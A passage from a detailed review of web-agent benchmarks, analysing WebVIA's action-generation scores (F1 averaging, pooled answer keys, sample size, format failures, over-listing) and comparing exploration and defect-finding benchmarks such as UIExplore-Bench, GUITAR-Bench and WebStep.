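| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.01 | 95.94 | 81.70 | 83.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.77 | 5.43 | 4.85 | 5.08 |

Every model except GPT-4o has higher recall than precision, by 7 to 22 points. The models found most of the actions in the ground-truth set and also listed a fair number that were not in it. Their F1 scores are within 3.6 points of each other.

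Most of these models are from 2025. The GPT-4o version is from November 2024, and the newest commercial model is the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Researchers have since moved on to much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) uses in a test of whether agents can find defects in apps. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models on the 87 samples, so the table is better evidence of how the test behaves than of what current models can do.

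The paper's claim that WebVIA-Agent "outperforms all baselines except Gemini-2.5-Pro" also contradicts its table. Gemini beats WebVIA-Agent only on recall, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 also beats it. Gemini ranks sixth of seven on F1.

### Why the reported F1 is lower than the harmonic mean

If F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the last two columns of the table should be identical. They differ, probably because of how Xu and colleagues averaged over pages, which they do not describe.

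Take a test with only two pages:

| | Actions listed | Ground-truth actions | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small page | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Large page | 16 | 20 | 16 | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |

There are at least three ways to get an overall F1 from this:

- Average the two F1 scores, which gives 77.8%.
- Average precision (75%) and recall (90%) first and take their harmonic mean, which gives 81.8%.
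- Add up the counts from both pages and calculate F1 once, which gives 83.3%.

The last method, called micro averaging, gives more weight to pages with many actions. Averages that give each group equal weight are usually called macro averages. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows the difference with 100 items in three categories. A model found only half the items in the smallest category, which lowered its macro recall to 74.4%, while its micro recall was 80.0%. For pages, Lipton and colleagues call the first method "per instance."

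Under the second and third methods, the overall F1 is exactly the harmonic mean of the overall precision and recall. WebVIA's overall F1 is not, so Xu and colleagues probably averaged the F1 scores of the individual pages.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the first method can never give a higher result than the second. They wrote about categories, but the same algebra works for pages. If page *i* has precision $P_i$ and recall $R_i$, and there are *n* pages, the gap between the two results is

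$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n\sum_i (P_i+R_i)}\sum_{i,j}\frac{(P_iR_j-P_jR_i)^2}{(P_i+R_i)(P_j+R_j)}$$

Each term in the second sum compares two pages and is zero if the ratio of precision to recall is the same on both. The gap is large when a model lists too much on some pages and too little on others. In WebVIA's table, all seven reported scores are below the harmonic mean, as the theorem requires.

GPT-5 has the largest gap, at 3.05 points, compared with 1.8 to 2.4 for the other models that followed the format. Its balance between extra and missing actions probably varied the most from page to page. Because of this larger gap, GPT-5 is 1.3 points behind o4-mini on reported F1 but practically level with it on the harmonic mean.

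The choice of method can reverse a ranking. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a change in a model's errors lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.48 under the first method but raised it from 0.50 to 0.55 under the second. They recommend the first method because it gives lower scores to models with lopsided errors, and they ask researchers to at least state which one they used. WebVIA's seven models rank in the same order under both methods.

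### Whether contributing to the pool helped

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed actions for the answer key. If that gave them an advantage, they should score higher than comparable models that did not contribute. GPT-4o scored too low to be useful for this comparison.

| | Average precision (%) | Average recall (%) | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 91.3 | 82.3 |
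| o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, WebVIA-Agent | 78.9 | 93.2 | 83.4 |

No advantage shows. Average precision, where an outsider would lose points for valid actions missing from the pool, is the same in both groups.

This is still a weak test. With three models in each group, differences in ability could hide a real advantage of a few points. The second group may also include unnamed contributors to the pool. Even if it doesn't, its members are not fully independent of the pool, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an earlier model in the same family as Claude Sonnet 4, and WebVIA-Agent was trained on action sequences generated by o4-mini. The comparison also cannot reveal a kind of control that all seven models overlook.

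Gemini's recall suggests that the models' proposals overlapped heavily. If Xu and colleagues scored the same Gemini answer that went into the pool, Gemini alone supplied about 96% of the ground-truth actions on an average page, and all the other contributors together added only about 4%.

The same assumption makes the contributors' precision puzzling, because every action of theirs that counted as wrong must be one the annotators had removed from the pool. The annotators would then have removed 26% of Gemini's actions and 18% of GPT-5's, although the test pages were probably synthetic ones on which every control was supposed to work.

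Some of these actions may have been valid but worded differently from the answer key, if the scoring program required exact matches. The models may also have given different answers when Xu and colleagues ran them again for scoring. The model outputs and the scoring code would show whether either happened.

### Whether 87 pages are enough

WebVIA-Agent leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.9 points of F1. Scores would differ somewhat on another 87 pages of the same kind, so a lead this small might not hold.

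Xu and colleagues do not publish per-page scores or confidence intervals. If a model's F1 had a standard deviation of 15 points across pages, the standard error of its average would be $15/\sqrt{87}$, or 1.6 points. The 95% margin of error would then be about ±3.2 points, which is larger than the lead.

The 15 points are an assumption, but the gap between the two versions of F1 offers a rough check. F1 on one page can be rewritten as

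$$F_1=\frac{P+R}{2}-\frac{(P-R)^2}{2(P+R)}$$

If $P+R$ doesn't vary too much, the gap is approximately the variance of $P-R$ across pages, divided by twice the average of $P+R$. For the six models that followed the format, this gives $P-R$ a standard deviation of 25 to 32 points. If precision and recall also vary independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation of F1 is about half that, or 12 to 16 points, so 15 is a reasonable guess.

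The margin for a single model is not quite what matters, however. Both models saw the same pages, and if they both do badly on the same difficult pages, those pages have little effect on the difference between them. The margin on the lead therefore depends on how strongly the two models' page scores are correlated:

| Correlation between the models' page scores | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
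| 0 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.5 | ±3.2 points |
| 0.8 | ±2.0 points |
| 0.9 | ±1.4 points |

The 1.9-point lead would be statistically significant if the correlation were 0.9, but not if it were 0.5, in which case the test would need about 235 pages to detect a lead of that size. The published averages don't show the correlation, but each model's score on each page would.

The paired bootstrap is a common way to use such a list. It draws pages at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many pages as the test, then calculates the difference between the two models' scores on that sample. After a few thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences serves as a confidence interval.

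Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, used paired bootstraps to compare ways of choosing where to click on a screen. On 600 tasks, one method missed 56 targets and another missed 69, a difference of 2.2 points. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 4.2 points, so even 600 tasks did not clearly separate the two. An action generation test scored by F1 would need fewer items for the same precision, because F1 varies less between items than a hit-or-miss score does. Even so, 87 pages probably cannot reliably rank models that are one or two points apart.

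A bootstrap over pages also leaves out the randomness of training, which can move scores by as much as these leads.

GPT-4o is far behind on this test. Gemini's precision is about 8 points below WebVIA-Agent's, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. The order of the top few models is uncertain.

### When the format fails

GPT-4o's F1 of 4.85% probably doesn't measure how well the model understood the pages. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score largely to GPT-4o's failure to follow the answer format, but they don't report how many of its answers were unusable. As a rough estimate, if each answer scored either zero or about 83%, like the other models' answers, about five of the 87 were usable.

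GPT-4o also did badly on a related test of whether models can tell if an action worked. It was right 34% of the time, while every other model was right at least 94% of the time. This test also required answers in a special format, so trouble with the format may explain both results.

For WebVIA's purposes, a badly formatted answer is a failure because the program cannot run the actions in it. But a single F1 score combines a model's ability to recognize actions with its ability to report them, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can tell what a page allows needs to separate the two.

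Shi and colleagues separate them by recording four facts about each answer:

1. whether the model returned anything at all
2. whether the whole answer follows the required syntax
3. which individual entries are usable
4. whether the list is complete

A program can check the first three without an answer key. If a benchmark published them, readers could see whether a score like GPT-4o's came from how the model read the page or how it wrote the answer.

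Newer models still have formatting problems. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, models had to list the shapes in a crowded picture as JSON, a standard format for structured data. Depending on the settings, 70% to 78% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers were not valid JSON. A strict program would have scored all of these as zero, but Shi and colleagues recovered the readable entries.

A model can also use the wrong word for the right thing. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote "diamond" 258 times where the correct name was "square", although the prompt listed the permitted names. After a program replaced "diamond" with "square", the average counting error for these lists fell from 5.42 to 0.42 shapes per picture. In WebVIA's format, the equivalent mistake would be writing `press[5]` instead of `click[5]`.

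Such repairs make the test more lenient, so publishing both scores would be best. The strict score shows whether the answers work in an existing system, and the repaired score is closer to what the model recognized.

### Listing nearly everything

Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to list nearly all the visible elements, yet its F1 is only 3.6 points below the best score. Listing this many elements lowers F1 only slightly, and sometimes raises it.

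To see why, let *L* be the number of actions in the answer and *G* the number in the ground-truth set, so that $F_1=2\,tp/(L+G)$. Adding an action that has probability *p* of being correct adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and always adds 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 on average if $2p$ is greater than the current F1, so *p* must be greater than half the current F1.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the list with the best expected F1 includes every item whose probability of being correct is at least half the best achievable F1. F1 can't exceed 100%, so this threshold is never above 50%. If the best achievable F1 is about 84%, the threshold is about 42%, so a model should list some actions that are more likely to be wrong than right.

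Suppose a page has 10 valid actions and a model lists 10, of which 8 are correct. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. If it adds three more actions, each with a 45% chance of being correct, then on average its precision falls to 72%, its recall rises to 93.5% and its F1 rises to 81.3%. This is close to the pattern of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in WebVIA's table, though nothing suggests that either model was optimizing for F1.

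The threshold also depends on the rest of the page. An action with a 40% chance of being correct is worth listing on a difficult page where the best achievable F1 is 70%, but not on an easy one where it is 90%.

Lipton and colleagues showed that when a model can't tell the items apart at all, its best strategy is to list everything. They warn about this with the example of a system that tagged medical articles with 26,853 possible subject terms. When the system had no useful information about a rare term, maximizing the average F1 per term made it apply that term very often.

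A short script that lists every interactive element on a page might score surprisingly well. If a page has 12 such elements and 9 belong in the ground-truth set, the script would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 85.7%, slightly higher than WebVIA-Agent's average. Gemini's precision of 74% suggests that about three quarters is a realistic share of elements to be in the set. A real script would lose some points because it would also have to choose search terms and combine steps such as typing and confirming. Xu and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of an 85% score reflects an understanding of the page.

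Whether over-listing is bad depends on what happens to the list. For WebVIA's explorer, an extra entry does less damage than a missing one. A variant of F1 called F2 treats recall as twice as important as precision:

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

F2, calculated from the average precision and recall in the table, is 90.6% for Gemini and 90.4% for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and WebVIA-Agent. Gemini moves from sixth place to a very narrow lead, and GPT-5 falls to sixth with 87.0%.

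*GUITAR-Bench* goes further and uses recall as its main score. It plants defects in apps and measures how many of them an agent reports. It puts precision in an appendix because an app may also have bugs that nobody planted, so a report that doesn't match a planted defect may still be correct. Action generation has the same problem when the ground-truth set is incomplete. But recall alone would give full marks to the script that lists everything, so a single-page test still needs some penalty for extra entries.

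### Lists and counts in *From Seeing to Reporting*

In a study from October 2026, Shi and colleagues examined reporting in newer models. Most of their experiments used GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they made 67,364 model calls in total. The models worked from images alone, without a DOM tree.

One experiment used 50 pictures, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five types. A program drew the shapes, so the correct answer was known exactly. The model had to list every shape with its type and position, then give the number of shapes of each type it had listed. Shi and colleagues compared these counts with the number of entries in the list.

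The models' lists and stated counts often disagreed. For a picture with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list of 173 entries, but the counts it gave in the same response added up to 188. It listed every shape correctly in 20 of the 50 pictures but gave wrong counts for 19 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 perfect lists, if "diamond" is counted as "square", and its stated counts were wrong every time.

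A test that asked only for the number of shapes would therefore have marked these models wrong on pictures whose shapes they had listed perfectly. This is a reason to score the list of actions itself and let a program do any counting. WebVIA's fixed sentence, "All operations on this page are completed", is a summary like a stated count, so a model might use it too early even if it can list the remaining actions correctly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

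The effect was strongest for long lists with several types of item. On photographs with only one type of object, the lists of GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 were not significantly more accurate than their stated counts. On aerial images and document pages, the lists missed 12% to 32% of the objects, so using the list instead of the stated count helped little or not at all.

#### Listing the elements of a screen

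The experiment closest to action generation was screen parsing, in which a model draws a box around every element on a screen. Shi and colleagues used 60 screens from each of two datasets, GroundCUA and ScreenParse. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. The main score was set error, the number of incorrect boxes plus the number of missed elements.

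On ScreenParse, the three models averaged between 13.3 and 16.2 errors per screen. Shi and colleagues classify screen parsing as a task on which models mostly report too much, which matches the pattern in WebVIA's table. The comparison is loose because a badly drawn box around a real button counts both as an incorrect box and as a missed element. WebVIA's models use identifiers, so they can't make that mistake. Screen parsing also covers elements that a user can't operate.

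Asking the same model again helped little. On the two screen datasets, 73% to 94% of the elements a model missed were absent from every repeated attempt. Asking a model to review its own list did not improve screen parsing overall either. In the experiments with shapes, adding "do not miss any" to the prompt had no measurable effect.

More reasoning could make over-listing worse. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-6.1's lowest and default reasoning settings on 20 GroundCUA screens. The default setting produced 18.7 more errors per screen (95% interval 5.8 to 34.3). It added 16.3 false entries per screen and did not reduce the number of missed elements.

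They also tested whether a second model could identify the false entries, by deleting everything in the first model's list that the second had not reported. The results on GroundCUA depended on which model was which:

| First model | Second model | Unconfirmed entries per screen | Share that matched a real element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42.6 | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34.6 | 12% |
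| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 | 13.8 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.9 | 72% |

Deleting the unconfirmed entries helped Gemini and GPT-6.1 in these pairs, but it removed mostly real elements from Sonnet 5.5's lists. Keeping only the elements that at least two of the three models reported produced 52% more errors than Sonnet 5.5 alone. A majority vote among models would therefore be a risky substitute for the human annotators who filtered WebVIA's pool.

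The choice of score also affects which entries are worth deleting. Deleting a group of entries reduces set error if fewer than half of them match real elements. It raises F1 only if the share that match is below half of the current F1. Shi and colleagues tried 54 combinations of a first and a second model across all their datasets. In 22 of them, the share was between the two thresholds, so deleting the doubtful entries would reduce the number of errors but probably lower F1.

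## From one page state to exploring a whole site

Besides listing actions well, WebVIA's explorer has to judge whether each action did anything useful and keep track of what it has already tried across the whole page. Xu and colleagues also tested the same seven models on judging actions and exploring whole pages, so their results show how far a model's score on a single page state predicts its performance in exploration.

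### Judging whether an action worked

The Interaction Verification Set has 53 cases, each with screenshots and DOM snapshots from before and after a sequence of actions. The model gives two answers for each case. "Pass" means the actions worked, and "terminate" means nothing new appeared, so there is no reason to explore further from there. WebVIA-Agent collected the cases, and people labeled them.

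| Model | Pass accuracy (%) | Terminate accuracy (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVIA-Agent | 98.11 | 86.79 | 91.51 |
| GPT-5 | 96.23 | 84.91 | 90.57 |
| o4-mini | 94.34 | 83.02 | 88.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.34 | 81.13 | 87.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.34 | 77.36 | 85.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 94.34 | 77.36 | 85.85 |
| GPT-4o | 33.96 | 62.26 | 48.11 |

The overall score is the average of the other two, except in the first row, where the average would be 92.45. The difference is one answer out of 106, and WebVIA-Agent ranks first with either score.

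Every model except GPT-4o got 50 to 52 of the 53 "pass" answers right. The "terminate" answers were harder, with 41 to 46 right. WebVIA-Agent's lead of five cases over the two Claude models is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Even if it correctly answered every case they did, plus five more, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

If the model answers "terminate" too early, the explorer misses everything beyond that state. If the model continues when nothing is new, the explorer tries the same controls again. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a model that tends to stop too early can get the same score as one that tends to continue too long.

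### Exploring 56 pages

For the exploration test, Xu and colleagues selected another 100 pages and had several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, explore them. They merged the models' screenshots, and annotators removed invalid, nonexistent and overly long interactions, which left 56 pages. The resulting answer key can be incomplete in the same way as the pooled action lists.

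Each model then ran inside the same exploration program. The program tries all the listed actions from a page state, which is the breadth-first part of the search. It then goes deeper into the states that revealed something new. Xu and colleagues scored the result on three measures:

- Completeness is the share of distinct interface elements that the agent successfully explored.
- Correctness is how often the agent judged correctly whether an action had its intended effect.
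- The deduplication rate reflects how well the agent avoided repeating actions, with a higher rate meaning fewer repeats.

They combined these as

$$\text{Overall}=0.40\cdot\text{Completeness}+0.35\cdot\text{Correctness}+0.25\cdot\text{Deduplication}$$

and describe the weights only as "empirically determined".

| Model | Overall (%) | Completeness (%) | Correctness (%) | Deduplication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
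| WebVIA-Agent | 89.63 | 93.12 | 97.71 | 72.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.87 | 86.26 | 95.07 | 80.36 |
| GPT-5 | 85.69 | 76.66 | 90.19 | 93.82 |
| o4-mini | 82.80 | 91.73 | 94.07 | 52.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81.35 | 75.86 | 94.06 | 72.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.83 | 92.61 | 95.39 | 5.60 |
| GPT-4o | 52.87 | 16.46 | 62.63 | 97.45 |

GPT-4o has the best deduplication rate because it did so little. That rate supplies 24 of its 53 points.

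The paper gives no formula for deduplication. Three of the seven rates are exact fractions of 55 or 56 pages (29/55, 40/55 and 45/56), which suggests that most pages got an all-or-nothing mark. If so, Gemini's 5.6% means that it repeated actions on nearly every page, not that 94% of its actions were repeats.

### How well the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

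$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Model | Single-state F1 | Overall exploration score | Single-state recall | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVIA-Agent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The rankings by F1 and by overall exploration score differ only in the order of o4-mini and GPT-5, so their correlation is 0.96. The correlation between recall and completeness is only 0.57, which is surprising because both seem to measure the ability to find everything there is to find. GPT-4o inflates both correlations, because its trouble with the answer format puts it last in every column. Without it, they fall to 0.94 and 0.31.

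Most of the disagreement about recall comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Excluding that model but keeping GPT-4o raises the correlation between recall and completeness to 0.94. So recall may usually be a good guide to completeness, with occasional large exceptions, but seven models are too few to tell how common the exceptions are.

The close match between F1 and the overall score partly reflects the choice of weights. Among the six models that followed the format, differences in deduplication move the overall score by up to 22 points, compared with 7 for completeness and 3 for correctness, so the ranking depends largely on which models avoid repeats. Models that list too much on one page also tend to repeat themselves when exploring. Precision alone predicts the overall ranking as well as F1 does, while recall has zero correlation with that ranking.

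If the overall score left out deduplication and kept the other two weights in proportion, Gemini would rise from sixth place to second. The correlation between F1 and the overall score would then fall from 0.96 to 0.57.

The F1 ranking is also fragile. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini are within 0.15 points of each other on F1, far less than the likely sampling error on 87 pages. Swapping GPT-5 and Gemini in the F1 ranking would lower the correlation from 0.96 to 0.75. Their overall exploration scores are 14 points apart, so even if the F1 order is correct, F1 is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

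### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

These two models have almost the same single-state scores and explore very differently.

| | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Completeness (%) | Deduplication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75.3 | 95.2 | 81.7 | 75.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 95.9 | 81.7 | 92.6 | 5.6 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 found 95.2% of the actions on single page states but explored only 75.9% of the elements on whole pages. One possible reason is that omissions compound, since a missed button can hide a whole window. If a model finds each control with probability *r*, and reaching a control takes *k* correct finds in a row, including the control itself, the chance of reaching it is $r^k$.

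A model with 95.2% recall would still reach about 91% of the controls at the second level. Completeness would fall to 75.9% only if a typical control were between five and six levels deep. Gemini's drop from 95.9% to 92.6% fits a depth of about two levels. Both models explored the same pages, so compounding can't explain both results.

The verification test doesn't explain the difference either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 score the same on it, yet Claude Sonnet 4's completeness is 10 points higher, despite its lower single-state recall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have stopped too early more often, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have continued too long. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may also have declared a page finished too soon once the prompt included its earlier clicks. Xu and colleagues warn that a short exploration can reflect either good planning or stopping too early. Telling which happened here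 would require the full record of each model's actions.

Gemini, by contrast, explored nearly everything, but Xu and colleagues report that it and o4-mini often repeated actions, such as clicking the same button again and again.

A test on one page state includes no history, so a list of actions the agent has already tried still gets full marks.

Agents with a goal also repeat actions. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that repeats made up about 21% of actions for one agent and 19% for another, which planned the whole task in advance.

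Claude Sonnet 3.7's overall score is almost 10 points higher than Gemini's. Ranking Gemini first would also be defensible for WebVIA's purposes, because missing a window does more damage than repeating a click. Gemini would have the higher score if the weight on deduplication were less than half its current value and the other weights grew in proportion.

### Exploring GitLab for 2,000 steps

UiPath's UIExplore-Bench tests exploration on a much larger site. Nica and colleagues use a private copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The agent's only goal is to discover what the site offers, and its changes persist for the rest of the run.

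The benchmark has three starting conditions. In Abundant, the agent is logged in and the site is full of projects. In Moderate, it is logged in but there are no projects. In Sparse, there are no projects or users, so the agent starts logged out and has to create an account to see most of the site. "Log out" is a valid action that could ruin a run, so Nica and colleagues disabled it in the first two conditions.

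The main measure is the number of distinct functionalities that have appeared by a given step. If $F_t$ is the set of functionalities on the page at step *t*, the agent's total after *T* steps is

$$\text{UFO}@T=\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}F_t\right|$$

where UFO stands for "UI-functionalities observed". Seeing the same button on a hundred pages adds nothing after the first time.

The grouping uses what a control does and how it looks. GitLab's link patterns show which links lead to the same kind of page. The `class` attribute, which sites use for styling, separates controls that look different, with handwritten rules for difficult cases. Two "Home" buttons with different designs may count as two functionalities, although they lead to the same place. These rules are specific to GitLab, so another site would need its own.

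Agents can work with structured access, which includes the DOM or accessibility tree, or from the screen alone. Nica and colleagues divide each agent's total by the average for three people who explored the Abundant version for an hour. That average was 2,382 functionalities by the structured count, which includes controls in the DOM that aren't visible, and 1,606 by the screen count, which includes only visible and usable controls.

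| Agent | Access | Abundant (%) | Moderate (%) | Sparse (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIExplore-AlGo | Structured | 80.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Breadth-first link search | Structured | 89.5 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 41.9 |
| Random choice of known elements | Structured | 70.9 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 33.7 |
| UIExplore-AlGo | Screen | 59.3 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| Random choice of known elements | Screen | 67.6 | 23.3 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

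The percentages in all three conditions are relative to the human results from Abundant. The 76.4% for Sparse means the agent, starting from an empty site, saw about three quarters as many functionalities as people saw on a full one. The averages of 77.2% and 59.0% have different denominators. The agent saw an average of 1,840 functionalities with structured access and 948 from the screen.

The random agent in the table always has the exact set of interactive elements, which is close to a perfect list of the valid actions in a single state. That is enough to do well in Abundant, where almost any click leads somewhere new. In Sparse, it sees only 118 functionalities, compared with 1,821 for UIExplore-AlGo.

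This comparison overstates the importance of strategy, because the random agent can click, scroll and go back but can't type, so it could never fill in a registration form. An action list in WebVIA's format would at least include typing.

UIExplore-AlGo, developed by Nica and colleagues, is an agent that combines two models from 2024. GPT-4o describes the page and suggests larger actions, such as "create project", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carries them out step by step. The agent stores what it has seen and done, then favors actions that seem new and likely to unlock more of the site. After finishing one area, it can return to an earlier page that still has promising actions.

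Memory also helps UIExplore-AlGo avoid repeats. A second measure divides the number of distinct functionalities an agent used by the number of steps it took. With structured access, UIExplore-AlGo used about 600 on average in 2,000 steps, compared with about 200 for the random agent. A simple depth-first search, which keeps following links from the newest page, did badly because it got stuck in GitLab's large help section.

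Reaching new states can depend on completing a single form. Nica and colleagues ran UIExplore-AlGo three times in the Moderate setting, using only the screen. Two runs had similar results, but in the third the agent failed to create a project in three attempts and did no better than the random agent. Because the agent prefers new actions, it avoided retrying the unfinished form. On a single-page test, the same mistake might make the agent miss one action on one page.

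The results in the table come from one run per condition, so small differences are unreliable. The measure also gives credit for seeing a control, whether or not the agent could operate it.

New functions also become harder to find as exploration continues. *SEE* (2026) measured how many steps its agent took to reach the functions described in the documentation of DingTalk, a workplace app. Covering 20% of them took about 60 steps, while covering 80% took about 400. Random exploration often failed to reach the higher coverage levels.

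### Finding planted defects

Newer agents explore much better than those of 2025, but they can still see a control without understanding what it does. *GUITAR-Bench* (November 2026) measures both abilities by having agents explore 20 web apps and report anything that seems broken. Ten of the apps are open-source projects, and the other ten imitate commercial products such as Gmail. Agents get 300 actions per app and see only screenshots.

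The apps contain 95 planted defects. To make them realistic, the researchers collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source projects and had a language model extract 26 recurring patterns. A model then added similar bugs to the test apps. A program repeated the same steps in the original and altered versions and kept a bug only if its symptom appeared in the altered one. People then checked 103 defects by hand and kept 95. This avoids relying on what several models happened to find, at least for the planted defects.

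Coverage is the share of elements in the app that ever appeared on the agent's screen. The agent reached a defect if an element that could trigger it appeared there. Recall is the share of defects that the agent correctly reported.

| Agent | Coverage (%) | Defects reached (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 80.0 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, simple program | 68.6 | 83.2 | 42.1 |
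| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, simple program | 65.1 | 82.1 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, simple program | 74.0 | 87.4 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, simple program | 61.3 | 78.9 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, simple program | 52.8 | 74.7 | 13.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, simple program | 58.9 | 71.6 | 6.3 |

The first two rows use the same model. The simple program gives it the last three screenshots, its own notes and a list of visited pages, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds its own planning and memory. Claude Code raised coverage by 11 points and recall by 30. With two other models, it raised coverage by 7 to 8 points but barely raised recall or slightly lowered it. The software around a model affects how much it explores, so a single-state score for the model alone can't fully predict exploration.

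Coverage doesn't guarantee that an agent notices problems either. In the simple program, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest coverage but reported far fewer defects than Claude Opus 5.5.

After reaching a defect, an agent still has to trigger it and recognize that something is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 triggered 81% of the defects it reached when run in the simple program and 88% when run in Claude Code. The share of triggered defects it recognized rose more, from 62% to 87%.

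Two examples show what can go wrong at each step. In one app, the "Create" button stops working when there is text in the search box. No model in the simple program found defects of this kind, usually because the agent never clicked the button after typing a search. A good list for the page would include both actions, but the defect appears only when they are combined. In another app, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. One agent performed the conversion and reported that it worked normally.

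Defects whose symptoms appeared on a later page were harder still. There were only eight of these, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found half of them, compared with 75% of the defects visible immediately. In one case, creating a storage bucket looked successful, but the dashboard log later showed the wrong name. To notice the error, the agent had to remember the name it had entered.

Coverage rose quickly over the first 150 actions and then slowed. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 actions added only 3 points to the best agent's recall. Results also varied between runs, with GLM-5.3-Flash's recall ranging from 19% to 32% over four attempts.

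*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also found that recognizing defects was the main bottleneck on phone apps. Its benchmark has 508 defects in 61 Android apps, and the best model's recall at the recognition stage was 57%.

### Exploration and execution scored separately

When an agent has a goal, exploration becomes a search for the right item. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark designed to separate this search from what the agent does after finding the item. It has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites, including a shop, a mail service and a housing site.

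Each site runs on a hidden model that records which items the agent has opened, what information has appeared on the page and which high-level actions the agent has taken. The site generates the page directly from this model, so the record is exact and needs no human annotator or AI judge.

Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opens before its final action is the correct one. Execution is the share of these successful explorations that end with a completed task.

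| Agent | Exploration (%) | Execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3 | 86.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 73.9 |
| Fara-7B | 47.3 | 75.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3 | 78.6 |

The agents differ much more in exploration than in execution. The three small models complete similar shares of tasks, but for different reasons. For example, UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl but is less reliable at carrying out the rest of the task.

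The execution scores are somewhat generous, because Chung and colleagues also credit an agent that finds the right item and gathers enough information but never takes the final action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an advantage because it received a list of interactive elements, while the others worked only from screenshots.

To control the difficulty, Chung and colleagues add decoys that look like the correct item in the search results and differ only on their own pages. For example, two bags may have the same title and price but different sellers. In relative terms, going from one decoy to three reduced exploration success by about 10% for the Claude and GPT agents and by 26% to 49% for the other four. Opening any of these items is a valid action on the results page, so even a perfect list of actions would not help an agent choose between them.

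## From listing valid actions to completing tasks

Suppose a user of the recipe site asks an agent to make the pancakes serve six. After choosing the right "Edit" button, the agent has to remember the number six, which appears nowhere on the site. If it opens the lentil soup by mistake, it has to notice and cancel. After saving the change, it has to stop, although all the controls still work. Action generation tests none of these abilities, because the model is given no goal.

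### Choosing and stopping

*Guides That Cause Actions* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an agent's difficulty lies in deciding what to do. Its benchmark, WebMRE, has 5,293 recorded steps from 541 tasks, and a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the recorded action. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write a one-sentence instruction for each step, such as which menu to open, and then the action.

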